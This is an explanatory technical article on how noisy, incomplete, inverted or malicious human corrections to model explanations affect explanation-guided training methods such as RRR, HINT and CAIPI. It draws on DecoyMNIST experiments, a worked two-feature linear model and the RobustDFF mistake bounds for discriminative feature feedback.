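# How noisy, mistaken or malicious corrections to explanations degrade machine-learning models

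## How models learn from corrected explanations, and how a correction can be wrong

A machine-learning classifier usually learns from labeled examples, such as pictures of handwritten digits, each stored with the digit it shows. The labels don't show why an answer is right, so some training methods also use human feedback on the model's explanations. The software displays each prediction with an explanation, which indicates the parts of the input that drove the prediction, often as a map of importance scores over pixels or words. A person inspects the explanation and supplies a correction, which is feedback on which parts of the input should or should not matter. The next round of training uses both the correction and the label.

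Researchers developed these methods to deal with shortcuts, which are features that predict the label in the training data but not in the conditions where people will use the model. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that sorted sugar beet leaf samples into healthy and diseased with 99% accuracy. Its explanations showed that it recognised diseased samples largely by the nutrient gel under the leaf. A plant biologist can see that the gel is irrelevant and pass that knowledge on to the model by correcting the explanation. This relies on the correction being right, and the harm a wrong one does depends on how the training procedure uses it.

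### DecoyMNIST

Much of the research on corrections uses DecoyMNIST, an artificial dataset that Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced in *Right for the Right Reasons*. It is a variant of MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each 28 pixels square. Every image in DecoyMNIST has a grey square of 4 by 4 pixels added in a randomly chosen corner. In the training images the shade of the square is 255 − 25*y*, where *y* is the digit, so a 0 comes with a white square (255), a 3 with a light grey one (180) and a 9 with a nearly black one (30). In the test images the shade is random.

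A network trained on these images can learn to classify them by the strokes of the digit or by the shade of the square. The strokes are the core feature, the part of the input that truly bears on the right answer. Both rules fit the training labels perfectly, so nothing in the labels favors the strokes. Ross and colleagues used a small network that scored 96% on the test images of plain MNIST. On DecoyMNIST, it scored 99.6% in training but 55% at test.

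These results are for an unguided model, which is the same model trained on labels alone and is the baseline in nearly all of this research. The drop varies considerably with the network. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, measured 78.9% at test with a convolutional network, and Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, measured 63.9% with a simpler one.

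DecoyMNIST is useful for studying bad corrections because the right correction is known to be exactly the 16 pixels of the square. An experimenter can damage that correction in a controlled way and observe the effect. This is much harder with medical images, where nobody has a full list of the shortcuts.

### The training loop

Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed the training loop now known as explanatory interactive learning (XIL). Friedrich and colleagues later divided it into four steps, which they call select, explain, obtain and revise.

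Suppose the program selects a picture of a 3 with a grey square in the top right corner. It may pick the picture at random or because the model's prediction is uncertain. The model predicts "3", and the program computes an explanation, commonly with one of three techniques. An input gradient measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM does something similar at a late layer of an image network and gives a coarser map. LIME switches parts of the input on and off many times and fits a simple model to the resulting predictions.

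In the obtain step, the person sees the picture, the prediction and the map. If the prediction and map both look right, Teso and Kersting ask for nothing further. If the prediction is wrong, they ask only for the right label. The person corrects the explanation only when the prediction is right but the explanation is wrong, as when the model correctly labels a "3" but the map highlights the grey square. The program then revises the model by training it on the enlarged data, and repeats the loop until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

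In most experiments, no person corrects the explanations. Friedrich and colleagues, for example, used a program to generate a mask for every training image and used all the masks from the start of training. A mask is a correction in the form of a map that marks each part of the input as relevant or irrelevant. These experiments test the revise step thoroughly, but they don't test what happens when a person misreads an explanation.

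### Three ways to use a correction

The oldest of the methods in common use penalises importance in the marked region. In right-for-the-right-reasons training, or RRR, Ross and colleagues minimise the following loss:

$$L = \sum_{n}\sum_{k} -y_{nk}\log \hat{y}_{nk} \;+\; \lambda_1 \sum_{n}\sum_{d}\left(A_{nd}\,\frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}}\sum_{k}\log \hat{y}_{nk}\right)^2 \;+\; \lambda_2\sum_i \theta_i^2$$

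The index *n* runs over training examples, *k* over classes (ten digits) and *d* over parts of the input (784 pixels). The first term is the usual cross-entropy, which grows as the predicted probability *ŷ* of the true label *y* falls. The last term is a standard penalty on large model weights *θ*.

The middle term contains the correction. Its derivative is the input gradient, the change in the model's summed log-probabilities for a small change in pixel *d* of image *n*. *A* is the mask, with a 1 for each pixel that someone has marked irrelevant and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying by *A* leaves only the squared gradients of the marked pixels in the sum. If the mask for the picture of the 3 is correct, the term penalizes any sensitivity to the 16 pixels of the square. The model still has to predict the digit, and it has the strokes left to predict it from.

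The formula does not test whether the marked pixels are irrelevant. A mask of zeros turns off the middle term, while a mask of ones penalises sensitivity to the whole image. This penalty is a general form of smoothing that can improve a model even though the mask contains no information about shortcuts.

The weight λ₁ sets how much the mask counts relative to the label. Developers normally tune such a number on held-out validation data, but validation images from the same source as the training data contain the same shortcut, so high accuracy on them is a poor guide to the right value. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the first two terms are about the same size, which in most of their experiments meant a value of 1,000. Being off by a factor of ten made little difference. At far higher values, the masks outweigh the labels so heavily that the model ends up guessing at random.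 At the recommended setting, the masks, including any mistakes in them, influence the model roughly as much as the labels do. Friedrich and colleagues instead chose the weights that gave the best accuracy on test images where the shade is random. Practitioners with real datasets often have no such images, so they should probably expect somewhat worse results.

Ross and colleagues chose to penalize the model for relying on the masked parts of the input rather than delete those parts, because human annotations may be inexact. The penalty raises the model's loss but still allows it to use them. With correct masks on all images, their network regained the accuracy it had on plain MNIST. In the 2025 experiments by Ghitu and colleagues, RRR raised test accuracy on DecoyMNIST from 63.9% to 92.2%.

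A second approach rewards importance in the right places. Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Taking a HINT*, worked on models that answer questions about images and that tend to reply "yellow" to any question about the colour of bananas, whatever the picture shows. For about 6% of the training data they had maps of human attention, which earlier researchers had collected by letting people unblur parts of an image until they could answer. Their method, HINT, works in these steps:

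1. For each region of the image, take the average human attention inside it and divide by the sum of the averages inside and outside. The result is a human importance score between 0 and 1.
2. Compute the model's own importance for the region by summing the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the region's features.
3. Find every pair of regions that the two scores rank in opposite orders, and add the gap between the model's two importance values to the loss.
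4. Add the ordinary task loss, multiplied by a weight, so that the model still learns to answer correctly.

HINT compares rankings because the model's importance values have no fixed scale. In 2019 it gained 7 percentage points over the base model on a benchmark whose typical answers differ between training and test. Friedrich and colleagues used a simpler version that takes the squared difference between a Grad-CAM map and a mask of the digit. It worked on DecoyMNIST (96.6%), but on DecoyFMNIST, which is built the same way with pictures of clothing, it scored 58.2% against 58.3% for the unguided model. They suspect that the reward was too weak to overcome the shortcut, a square in the image that a model can still use while giving weight to the garment.

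In an RRR mask a 1 means "irrelevant", but in a HINT mask it means "relevant". Software that reads correct masks under the wrong convention reverses the meaning of every one.

The third approach changes the training data and leaves the loss unchanged. In CAIPI, the original XIL method of Teso and Kersting, the program turns each correction into counterexamples by copying the image, keeping the label and altering the marked part, for instance by filling it with random values. The training set then contains several more copies of the picture of the 3, all labelled "3" but with squares of different shades, so the shade becomes a worse predictor. Teso and Kersting show that such copies make a linear classifier less sensitive to the direction in which the copies differ. The procedure needs no gradients, so it works with any kind of model.

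In their 2018 experiment on clothing images with decoy squares, test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one altered copy per image and 85% with three. The gradient penalty also gave 85%. Using a different network, Friedrich and colleagues later found that accuracy rose from 58.3% to 87.7%. However, the unaltered images, which contain the shortcut, stay in the training set. With this method, unlike with RRR, a wrong correction also creates false data. If a user marks part of a digit's stroke as irrelevant, the program generates damaged digits and adds them to the training set as good examples.

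### Kinds of faulty correction

All three methods assume that the correction is right. Teso and Kersting simulated users whose corrections were always correct and complete, and noted in a footnote that real users' corrections may be incomplete or noisy, especially if the users aren't experts. They suggested giving the counterexamples less weight in that case. Schramowski and colleagues made the same assumption two years later and left wrong feedback and adversarial attacks for future work.

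A correction can go wrong in several ways. Some faults only waste the user's effort, while others penalise what the model should learn. The table illustrates these faults using the picture of the 3 with its square in the top right corner and a penalty method such as RRR.

| Correction | Pixels marked irrelevant | What the model can still use freely |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The 16 pixels of the square | The digit |
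| Incomplete | 8 pixels, one half of the square | The digit and the other half of the square |
| Arbitrary | A blank block of 5 by 3 pixels in the middle of the top edge | The digit and the whole square |
| Misplaced | A 4 by 4 block two columns too far left | The digit and half of the square |
| Over-broad | A 12 by 12 block in the corner, covering the square and the upper curve of the 3 | The rest of the digit |
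| Inverted | The 768 pixels outside the square | The square |
| Malicious | Whatever suits the attacker, for example the gaps on the left that distinguish a 3 from an 8 | Whatever the attacker left unmarked |

Friedrich and colleagues used the incomplete and arbitrary masks in this form, and also tried empty ones. Ghitu and colleagues tested four faults that they call shrink, dilation, shift and misposition. Shrinking a mask makes it incomplete, and dilating it makes it over-broad once it reaches the core feature. Shift moves the mask a small distance, and misposition moves it a large one. A misplaced mask amounts to an arbitrary correction if it lands on blank background, but if it lands on the digit, it penalises core features and leaves the shortcut unpenalised.

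Corrections can be incomplete across a dataset as well as within an image, since users will rarely annotate everything. Under RRR, an image without a mask adds nothing to the penalty. Ross and colleagues tested this on tiny coloured images that two different rules classified equally well. Masks on roughly 5% of the images were enough to move the model from one rule to the other, and 0.2% was enough when every training batch included some annotated images.

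A correction is malicious if the person who chose it wants the model to fail or to rely on a particular feature. It may look the same, pixel for pixel, as an honest mistake, but an attacker can choose the error for its effect and repeat it on every image of a class.

Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) point out in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that noise in an explanation can do harm in more ways than noise in a label, because an explanation can convey much more information. For example, the picture of the 3 can have only nine false labels, but there are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible masks over its 784 pixels.

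### Faults in the explanation

Some failures that look like user error come from the explanation. Schramowski and colleagues list two assumptions behind XIL. The explanation must be faithful, meaning it reflects what the model really uses, and the user's feedback must be faithful too. Either assumption can fail without the other.

Suppose the model relies on the grey square but the map highlights only the strokes of the 3. A careful user sees a right answer for apparently right reasons and corrects nothing. Friedrich and colleagues show an actual case, in which a Grad-CAM map of an unguided DecoyMNIST model gives no importance to the decoy corner, although the squares lowered the model's test accuracy by about 20 points. CAIPI's design makes the problem worse because users can mark only the parts that the explanation flagged as relevant. If the explanation misses something, even a competent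 user's correction will be incomplete.

The opposite error occurs when the map highlights something that the model does not use. The user correctly marks it as irrelevant, but the correction does not improve the model. Teso and colleagues describe such corrections as effort wasted on artifacts of the explanation. They also warn that a hostile party can manipulate explanations to make a faulty model look trustworthy, which would mislead honest users into approving it.

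Under RRR and HINT, an unreliable explanation can do damage even when the mask is perfect, because the loss is computed from an explanation. Ghitu and colleagues stress that an input gradient describes the model at a single point, and that a tiny change in the input can alter the gradient drastically. Training may reduce the gradient in the corner to zero on the training images while the model remains sensitive to squares of a slightly different shade. Fixing this requires a different explanation method or penalty, and better annotators would not help. An experiment that reports a failed correction therefore needs to establish whether the mask was wrong or the explanation was unreliable.

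### Measuring the damage

Ordinary accuracy is measured on test data in which the shortcut still works, and shifted accuracy on test data in which it no longer predicts the label, as in the DecoyMNIST test set. The two can move in opposite directions. When Schramowski and colleagues applied RRR to their sugar beet network, ordinary accuracy fell from 99% to 95%. But when they replaced the background of the test images with an average colour value taken from the full training images, the corrected network scored 82% and the uncorrected one 50%. Someone who measured only ordinary accuracy would have thought this useful correction was harmful, and could have mistaken a correction that strengthened the shortcut for an improvement.

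Average accuracy can also hide poor performance on some kinds of cases. Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the subgroup of test cases where it does worst. Ghitu and colleagues report it for ISIC, a collection of skin lesion photographs in which about half of the benign cases show a coloured patch next to the lesion. Their groups are benign with a patch, benign without one, and cancerous. The unguided model averaged 82.0% over the groups and scored 51.7% on the worst. RRR lowered the average to 72.5% but raised the worst-group score to 63.0%. Whether the corrections helped depends on which of these numbers matters to the user, and a study that reported only the average would miss the improvement in the worst group.

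None of these accuracies shows what the model looks at. Friedrich and colleagues therefore introduced the wrong-reason score, the share of a known wrong region that the explanation highlights:

$$\mathrm{WR}(X,M) = \frac{\mathrm{sum}\left(b_\alpha\!\left(\mathrm{norm}^{+}(\mathrm{expl}(X))\right)\circ M\right)}{\mathrm{sum}(M)}$$

To compute the score, one sets the negative values in the explanation of image *X* to zero and rescales the rest to run from 0 to 1. The function *b* then turns values above a threshold α into 1 and all others into 0. The threshold can be the average pixel value over all the explanations in the test set. Multiplying by the mask *M* keeps only the known wrong region, and dividing by the number of pixels in that region gives the share that is highlighted. If 4 of the 16 pixels in the grey square pass the threshold, the score is 25%.

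The score depends heavily on the explanation method. For the unguided DecoyMNIST model, it was 23.1% with input gradients, 38.7% with Grad-CAM and 59.8% with LIME. After RRR training, the scores were 0.0%, 13.3% and 32.1%. RRR penalises input gradients during training, so the 0.0% shows little more than that the optimisation worked. The Grad-CAM and LIME scores are better evidence, and they suggest that the model relied less on the square after training but may not have stopped using it.

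On the ISIC images, no method in the 2022 comparison improved test accuracy, but RRR lowered the wrong-reason score for the coloured patches from 33.2% to 16.6% with input gradients and from 35.2% to 27.4% with Grad-CAM. The corrected model's maps also highlighted the dark corners of many photographs, which the researchers had not known about. Ghitu and colleagues warn that when corrections suppress only some of a model's shortcuts, it may rely more on the others. Test accuracy will not reveal such a shift if the test photographs also have dark corners. The wrong-reason score will not reveal it either, because someone has to know about a wrong region before they can draw a mask for it.

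## What the training objective does with a wrong correction

A wrong correction changes either the training loss or the training data, and in a simple enough model one can calculate the result exactly. The two-feature model below is an illustration, not a published experiment. Joshi and He (2021) solved a very similar model in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* to study training examples that people had edited.

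### A model with two features

The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The core feature is *y* plus Gaussian noise of variance 1, and the shortcut is *y* plus Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, so the shortcut is the cleaner signal in the training data. The model's prediction is the sign of a weighted sum of the two, with weight *w*₁ on the core feature and *w*₂ on the shortcut.

The input gradient of a linear model is just its weights, so the RRR penalty on a marked feature is λ times its squared weight. With squared error as the prediction loss and unlimited training data, the average loss is

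$$(1-w_1-w_2)^2 + w_1^2\,(1+p_1) + w_2^2\,(0.25+p_2)$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the penalties on the core feature and the shortcut. Each equals λ times the share of training examples whose mask marks that feature as irrelevant. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$w_j=\frac{a_j}{1+a_1+a_2},\qquad a_1=\frac{1}{1+p_1},\qquad a_2=\frac{1}{0.25+p_2}$$

Without corrections, *a*₁ is 1 and *a*₂ is 4, which makes the weights 1/6 and 2/3. If every mask correctly marks the shortcut and λ is 10, *a*₂ falls to 1/10.25 and the weights become 0.48 and 0.05.

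With σ² = *w*₁² + 0.25*w*₂², ordinary accuracy is Φ((*w*₁ + *w*₂)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Shifted accuracy assumes that the shortcut centres on +1 or −1 at random with equal probability. The shortcut then indicates the correct class half the time, so shifted accuracy is the average of Φ((*w*₁ + *w*₂)/σ) and Φ((*w*₁ − *w*₂)/σ). The table uses λ = 10.

| Corrections | Core weight | Shortcut weight | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
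|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.17 | 0.67 | 99% | 54% |
| Correct | 0.48 | 0.05 | 86% | 84% |
| Inverted | 0.02 | 0.79 | 98% | 50% |
| Over-broad (both features marked) | 0.08 | 0.08 | 97% | 72% |
| 90% correct, 10% inverted | 0.31 | 0.07 | 89% | 83% |
| Half correct, half inverted | 0.12 | 0.14 | 97% | 71% |

An inverted correction moves weight onto the shortcut. It penalizes use of the core feature, so the model fits the labels with the remaining features. Shifted accuracy is only 4 points lower than with no correction, because the uncorrected model already relied mostly on the shortcut. It is 34 points lower than with a correct correction.

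The damage can be greater where the unguided model was sound. The penalty adds to the noise variance in the formula, so penalising a feature affects the weights exactly as adding that much noise to it would. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) analyses such noise in a linear model where the core feature causes the label and the shortcut only shares a cause with the core feature. Without added noise, the shortcut gets a weight of zero, but noise on the core feature shifts weight to it. If all the other quantities in the paper's formula equal 1, noise of variance 10 lowers the core feature's weight from 1 to 0.13 and raises the shortcut's from 0 to 0.43. An inverted correction with λ = 10 would do the same, so the model would acquire a shortcut that it would not have learned from the labels alone.

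The over-broad correction raises shifted accuracy from 54% to 72% even though it does not identify the shortcut. It penalises every feature equally, which is ordinary weight decay. The shortcut had a large weight because its noise was low, and adding 10 to both 0.25 and 1 makes the two features' weights nearly equal. This benefit depends on the data. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) analyses a linear setting in which the model learns spurious correlations only with regularisation.

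Scattered errors partly cancel because the model uses the same pair of weights for all inputs, so only the average penalty matters. With 10% of the masks inverted, the penalty is 9 on the shortcut and 1 on the core feature, and shifted accuracy is only a point lower than with perfect masks. The penalty also has diminishing returns. The first unit of penalty cuts *a*₂ from 4 to 0.8, while raising the penalty from 9 to 10 only cuts it from 0.108 to 0.098, so losing a tenth of the correct masks has little effect.

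This works only if there are correct masks to offset the wrong ones. If 10% of the examples have inverted masks and the rest have no masks, shifted accuracy is 52%, slightly worse than with no corrections. If all annotators misread the images in the same way, collecting more masks from them won't help, because the average stays wrong.

### Why ordinary validation data miss the damage

The six rows' ranking by ordinary accuracy is almost exactly the reverse of their ranking by shifted accuracy. A developer choosing between the two models on ordinary validation data would prefer the inverted correction (98%) to the correct one (86%), and would get the highest accuracy by discarding the corrections (99%). The shortcut still works in those data and predicts better than the core feature, so any correction that reduces the model's reliance on it looks harmful.

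Whether a developer would notice an inverted correction from ordinary accuracy depends on how strong the shortcut is. If the shortcut's noise variance is 4 instead of 0.25, it predicts the label less well than the core feature. Ordinary accuracy is then 86% with the correct correction and 75% with the inverted one, so the developer would notice the mistake.

Kaushik and colleagues found both patterns in text experiments in 2020. They trained a linear classifier on 1,700 film reviews in which people had marked the passages that make a review positive or negative. It scored 87.8% on other film reviews and 79.9% on Yelp reviews of businesses. Replacing the marked passages with noise, as an inverted correction might, lowered accuracy by about 11% on film reviews and 28.7% on Yelp. Replacing everything else with noise, as a correct one might, lowered accuracy by about 10% on film reviews but raised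 it by 1.5% on Yelp. Because the two drops on film reviews were so similar, testing on film reviews alone would have done little to show which change was the mistake.

They also fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Here accuracy on familiar data fell by about 20% when noise replaced the important words and by 6.2% when it replaced the other words, so ordinary validation would have given the right answer.

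A drop in accuracy does not prove that a correction was wrong, even on shifted data. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020) shows that removing a truly spurious feature can raise a linear model's error, because the feature may carry information about core features that the training data don't cover. One case in the paper has three core features and a single training example, which contains no information about two of them. A model that uses the spurious feature implicitly assigns those two features weights of 2 and −2, and only one of these is a good estimate. A model without the spurious feature assigns both a weight of 0. Which model has the lower error depends on the true weights and on which directions the training data don't cover.

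The two-feature calculation misses this effect because it assumes unlimited data. Ross and colleagues saw something similar with their tiny coloured images, which two different rules fit. When they penalised the pixels used by the rule that the network normally learns, accuracy fell unless the training set was large enough. They suggest that the other rule may be harder to learn.

### The same mistake under reward methods and counterexamples

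The two-feature model also lets us compare RRR with the other ways to use a correction. The reward method of Friedrich and colleagues adds the squared difference between the importance map and the mask to the loss. With λ = 10 and a correct mask, this term is 10[(*w*₁ − 1)² + *w*₂²]. HINT instead uses a ranking loss. If the mask ranks the core feature first, a ranking loss of the same strength adds 10(*w*₂ − *w*₁) when the shortcut has the larger weight and nothing otherwise.

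For counterexamples, suppose each training example gets one altered copy with the same label. The program replaces the value of every marked feature with that feature's value from another example, chosen at random separately for each feature. The table gives ordinary accuracy, then shifted accuracy.

| Corrections | Penalty (RRR) | Reward, squared distance | Reward, ranking | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
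| Correct | 86% / 84% | 84% / 84% | 96% / 73% | 93% / 81% |
| 90% correct, 10% inverted | 89% / 83% | 87% / 84% | 96% / 73% | 94% / 78% |
| Half correct, half inverted | 97% / 71% | 97% / 72% | 96% / 73% | 98% / 61% |
| Over-broad | 97% / 72% | 97% / 72% | 99% / 54% | 98% / 61% |
| Inverted | 98% / 50% | 98% / 50% | 99% / 54% | 98% / 51% |
| Arbitrary | 99% / 54% | 57% / 53% | 91% / 70% | 99% / 54% |

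In the over-broad row, the reward mask marks neither feature as relevant. The arbitrary row adds a third feature of pure noise with variance 1. The mask marks it as irrelevant for RRR and counterexamples, and as the only relevant feature for the reward methods.

An arbitrary correction is harmless under RRR because the noise feature was not useful for prediction anyway. Under the squared-distance reward, the same correction ruins the model, because the mask sets a target of 1 for the noise feature's importance and the model ends up giving it a weight of 0.91. This is one of the few mistakes that ordinary validation would catch. Ross and colleagues decided against rewarding importance partly because nobody knows in advance how large the gradient in a relevant area should be. In a real image, the harm would depend on how much the marked region varies, since a weight on a constant background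 changes nothing.

Incomplete corrections also have different effects under the two methods. If an RRR mask misses part of the shortcut, such as half of the grey square, the model can still use that part freely, so the correction merely does less good. If a squared-distance reward mask misses part of the digit, the target for those strokes is zero, so the loss penalises a core feature. An annotator who highlights only the most telling stroke of a 3 therefore does some harm.

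The ranking loss is the least harmed by wrong corrections, but it is also the least effective. A correct ranking brings shifted accuracy to only 73%, because the loss falls to zero once the two weights are equal. An inverted ranking has no effect, since the unguided model already ranks the shortcut first. Friedrich and colleagues likewise note that a reward strategy can't guarantee that a model avoids a shortcut.

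With counterexamples, a wrong correction can strengthen the shortcut. If a user marks the strokes of a 3 as irrelevant, only the grey square still correlates with the label in the altered copies, so the model learns to ignore the strokes. In the two-feature model, the core weight falls to 0.06 and the shortcut weight rises to 0.78.

The original examples dilute correct corrections too, and raising shifted accuracy from 81% to 84% takes four copies per example instead of one. The choice of replacement values also matters. Teso and Kersting list taking them from other examples of the same class as one option. In DecoyMNIST, a square from another 3 has the same shade, so such copies would not discourage the shortcut.

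Joshi and He studied the reverse kind of counterexample, in which a person edits the relevant part of a text so that the label changes. Their linear model does not use the shortcut if the edits cover every core feature. But a core feature that nobody edits stays the same while the label flips, so it looks like a shortcut. They prove that if the edited features carry too little of the core signal, the model has a higher error than one trained without edited examples.

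Their 2021 experiments with RoBERTa, another pretrained language model, suggest that this also happens in deep networks. They trained it to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using 1,400 examples in which people had changed the label only by inserting words. The edits were all valid, but they were too similar, and the model scored 55% on test examples where a negation changed the label. The same model trained on the same number of ordinary examples scored 69%.

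### The role of λ

In the two-feature model with correct masks, shifted accuracy is 76%, 84% and 84% at λ values of 1, 10 and 100, while ordinary accuracy falls from 95% to 86% and then 84%. A developer who tuned λ on ordinary validation data would therefore set it to zero. With inverted masks, ordinary accuracy stays at 98% or 99% for all three values, so the developer would see no sign of a problem in the validation results.

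A high λ does not magnify the effect of a minority of wrong masks. With 10% of the masks inverted, the same three values of λ give shifted accuracies of 74%, 83% and 84%. As λ grows, the ratio of the core weight to the shortcut weight approaches the ratio of correct to inverted masks, here 9 to 1, and the labels stop affecting it.

However, both weights shrink towards zero. At λ = 100, the average output for a positive example is only 0.09, compared with 0.50 when all masks are correct. The sign of the output is still informative with unlimited data, but with real data and imperfect optimisation, a signal this weak could easily be lost. Even with correct masks, the predictions of Ross and colleagues' networks were no better than guesses at very high values of λ. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023) point out in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* that reducing a network's gradients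 everywhere also reduces them in the masked region.

The recommendation to raise λ until the two loss terms are about equal does not protect against bad masks, because it is based only on the size of the terms. When comparing methods, it also matters which term λ multiplies. In HINT, λ multiplies the ordinary task loss, so raising it weakens the corrections. Selvaraju and colleagues set it to 10.

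### Where deep networks may behave differently

A small gradient at the training points means that a linear model is insensitive to the feature, because its gradient is the same everywhere. A deep network's gradient can vary, so the network may still depend on the feature. On DecoyMNIST, for example, a network's output could be flat around each of the ten training shades and change steeply between them. The network would incur no RRR penalty on the training images and could still use the square's shade to predict the digit.

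Heo and colleagues analysed this problem with a Gaussian process, a method that fits a curve by assuming a degree of smoothness. They forced the gradient along the shortcut to be zero at every training point, then derived a lower bound on how much the output still changes when the shortcut's value changes. The bound grows with the size of that change and shrinks only as the assumed curve becomes smoother. In a test with a three-layer network and two features, the decision boundary did not depend on the shortcut near each training point but curved between the points, and strong weight decay straightened it.

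Ghitu and colleagues explain the same weakness with a Taylor expansion. When the shortcut feature changes, the output changes by the gradient times that change, plus a curvature term that grows with the square of the change. RRR suppresses only the gradient term. Their 2025 method also penalises gradients at points around each training example, which should make correct masks more effective, and presumably wrong masks too.

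An inverted correction is therefore less certain to move weight onto the shortcut in a deep network. The network might satisfy an inverted mask at the training images and still use the strokes. Smoothing the network prevents this but also weakens its response to core features. Heo and colleagues tested RRR with correct masks on a version of DecoyMNIST in which half of each image is a decoy. The gradient in the decoy half was tiny (a median of 0.0023), but it was typically about a quarter as large as the gradient in the digit half, so training had flattened both. Accuracy was 72.5%, compared with 96.9% when they also trained the network to withstand changes to the decoy half.

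Weight decay can also hide the effect of the masks. When Ghitu and colleagues left weight decay at its tuned value on DecoyMNIST, the worst-group accuracy of RRR and three other methods did not change with the share of images that had masks. If weight decay produces most of that accuracy, an experiment with damaged masks may show no drop because the masks had little influence.

The two-feature model probably overstates the harm from incomplete corrections. If the shortcut consists of two identical halves and the mask covers only one, a linear model moves all its weight to the other half without penalty, and shifted accuracy stays at 54%. Yet Friedrich and colleagues found that masks covering half of the grey square worked almost as well under RRR as complete ones. They used a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole image, so reducing its response to grey in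 one half of the square probably reduces it in the other half too. Counterexamples worked much less well with half masks, because the altered copies still contained part of the square in its original shade.

The two-feature model may understate the harm from scattered errors. In a linear model, correct masks offset inverted ones because all inputs share the same weights. Deep networks share much of their processing between inputs, and Ross and colleagues found a wide range of settings in which their network learned a mixture of two rules, which suggests that some averaging occurs. But a deep network can treat different inputs differently. Correct masks on pictures of an 8 may do little to offset wrong masks on every picture of a 3, and an attacker who can choose where the errors go could exploit this.

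## Mathematical guarantees when the teacher makes mistakes

The exact results for the two-feature model cover only that simple model and a few chosen patterns of error. A mathematical guarantee limits the damage from any set of errors up to a given number, including errors an adversary picks. Most guarantees for faulty corrections concern discriminative feature feedback, a training protocol that Dasgupta, Dey and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Learning from discriminative feature feedback*.

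### Corrections that name a difference

In this protocol, the learning program receives examples one at a time. It predicts a label for each and cites an earlier example with that label as its explanation. The teacher responds only if the label is wrong, giving the right label and a feature that is true of the new example but false of the cited one. For instance, if the program calls a seahorse a mammal because it resembles a horse, the teacher replies that the seahorse is a fish and lives in water.

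This feature doesn't separate all fish from all mammals, since whales also live in water. The theory only assumes that the examples fall into *m* groups, called components, such as land mammals or bony fish. All examples in a component have the same label, and for any two components with different labels, at least one feature is true of every example in one and false of every example in the other. The learner doesn't know the components. A decision tree with *m* leaves fits this description, with one component per leaf.

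The learner keeps a list of rules, each built around one earlier example. After the seahorse correction, the horse's rule gains the condition "does not live in water". Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if the teacher never errs, the learner makes at most *m*² mistakes, no matter how many features there are. In their 2018 demonstration on 101 animals with 21 features, a program chose the separating features at random, and the learner made 14 mistakes before it converged.

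### Exceptions, and why the learner can't treat them as true

Suppose the learner calls a lizard a mammal, again citing the horse, and the teacher replies "has claws". This is true of the lizard and false of the horse, but cats and bears also have claws. The horse's rule now excludes them permanently, because the 2018 algorithm never removes a condition.

Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, let the teacher err arbitrarily on up to *k* examples, which they call exceptions. The label, the feature or both may be wrong. A second number, *s*, is the largest number of exceptions that come with the same misleading feature against the same component. If five errors all give "has claws" against the horse, *s* is 5, and if they give five different features, *s* is 1. The learner can ignore some wrong features immediately because it can see that they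 do not separate the two examples.

One could keep the 2018 algorithm and treat the errors as true, since any consistent labelling fits some set of components, but the number of components can then grow with the number of features, *F*. Dasgupta and Sabato prove that *m* + *Fk* components are always enough to absorb *k* exceptions, and they give a case in which a single exception raises the number from 1 to at least *F* + 1. In this case, every string of *F* binary digits is an example, and all have the label 0, so one component covers them. Then the teacher gives the all-zero string the label 1. Each of the *F* strings that contain exactly one 1 differs from the all-zero string in a single position, and no two of them share that position. No single feature can separate two of these strings from the all-zero string, so each needs its own component.

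The guaranteed limit on mistakes grows with the square of the number of components. With 10 components and 21 features, 5 exceptions could raise the limit from 100 mistakes to 13,225. With 1,000 features, they could raise it to about 25 million, and with unlimited features there is no guarantee.

### How RobustDFF limits the damage

Dasgupta and Sabato therefore designed an algorithm, RobustDFF, that allows for exceptions directly. The designer supplies *m*, *k* and *s*, and the learner works as follows:

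1. If the new example satisfies a rule, predict the rule's label and cite its example. Otherwise, predict the label of the first example ever seen.
2. If a rule's prediction was wrong, add one to that rule's count for the feature that the teacher named.
3. When more than *s* mistakes have named the same feature, add the opposite of that feature to the rule as a condition and reset the count to zero.
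4. Delete the rule if it has grown too long or has collected too many mistakes that cannot be genuine.
5. If no rule applied and the default prediction was wrong, start a new rule from the new example, with no conditions.

Step 3 protects sound rules. At most *s* exceptions can name the same misleading feature, so at least one of the *s* + 1 witnesses is genuine. With *s* = 1, the horse's rule still covers cats after a single exception naming "has claws".

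Exceptions can start bad rules in step 5, which step 4 later removes. A sound rule needs at most *m* − 1 conditions, one for each other component, so a longer rule must come from an exception. The second test in step 4 removes bad rules that stay short. For example, if a sound rule has 6 of a possible 9 conditions, at most 3 of the features in its counts can be genuine. The learner therefore ignores the 3 largest counts and deletes the rule if the rest add up to more than *k*.

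The number of mistakes is at most

$$(m+k)\,\bigl((s+1)(m-1)+k+2\bigr)$$

The first factor limits the number of rules, with at most *m* coming from sound examples and at most *k* from exceptions. The second limits the number of mistakes per rule, including the mistake that created the rule.

With 10 components and no exceptions, the bound is 110 mistakes. Five exceptions raise it to 375 with *s* = 1 and to 915 with *s* = 5. The number of exceptions is the same, so the extra 540 mistakes come from allowing for coordinated errors. Most of them arise while the learner is receiving correct feedback. With *s* = 5, the learner must make six mistakes before it adopts any condition, so a sound rule with nine conditions can take 54 mistakes to complete, compared with 18 when *s* = 1. A designer who sets *s* to 5 as a precaution accepts this delay even if the errors turn out to be unrelated.

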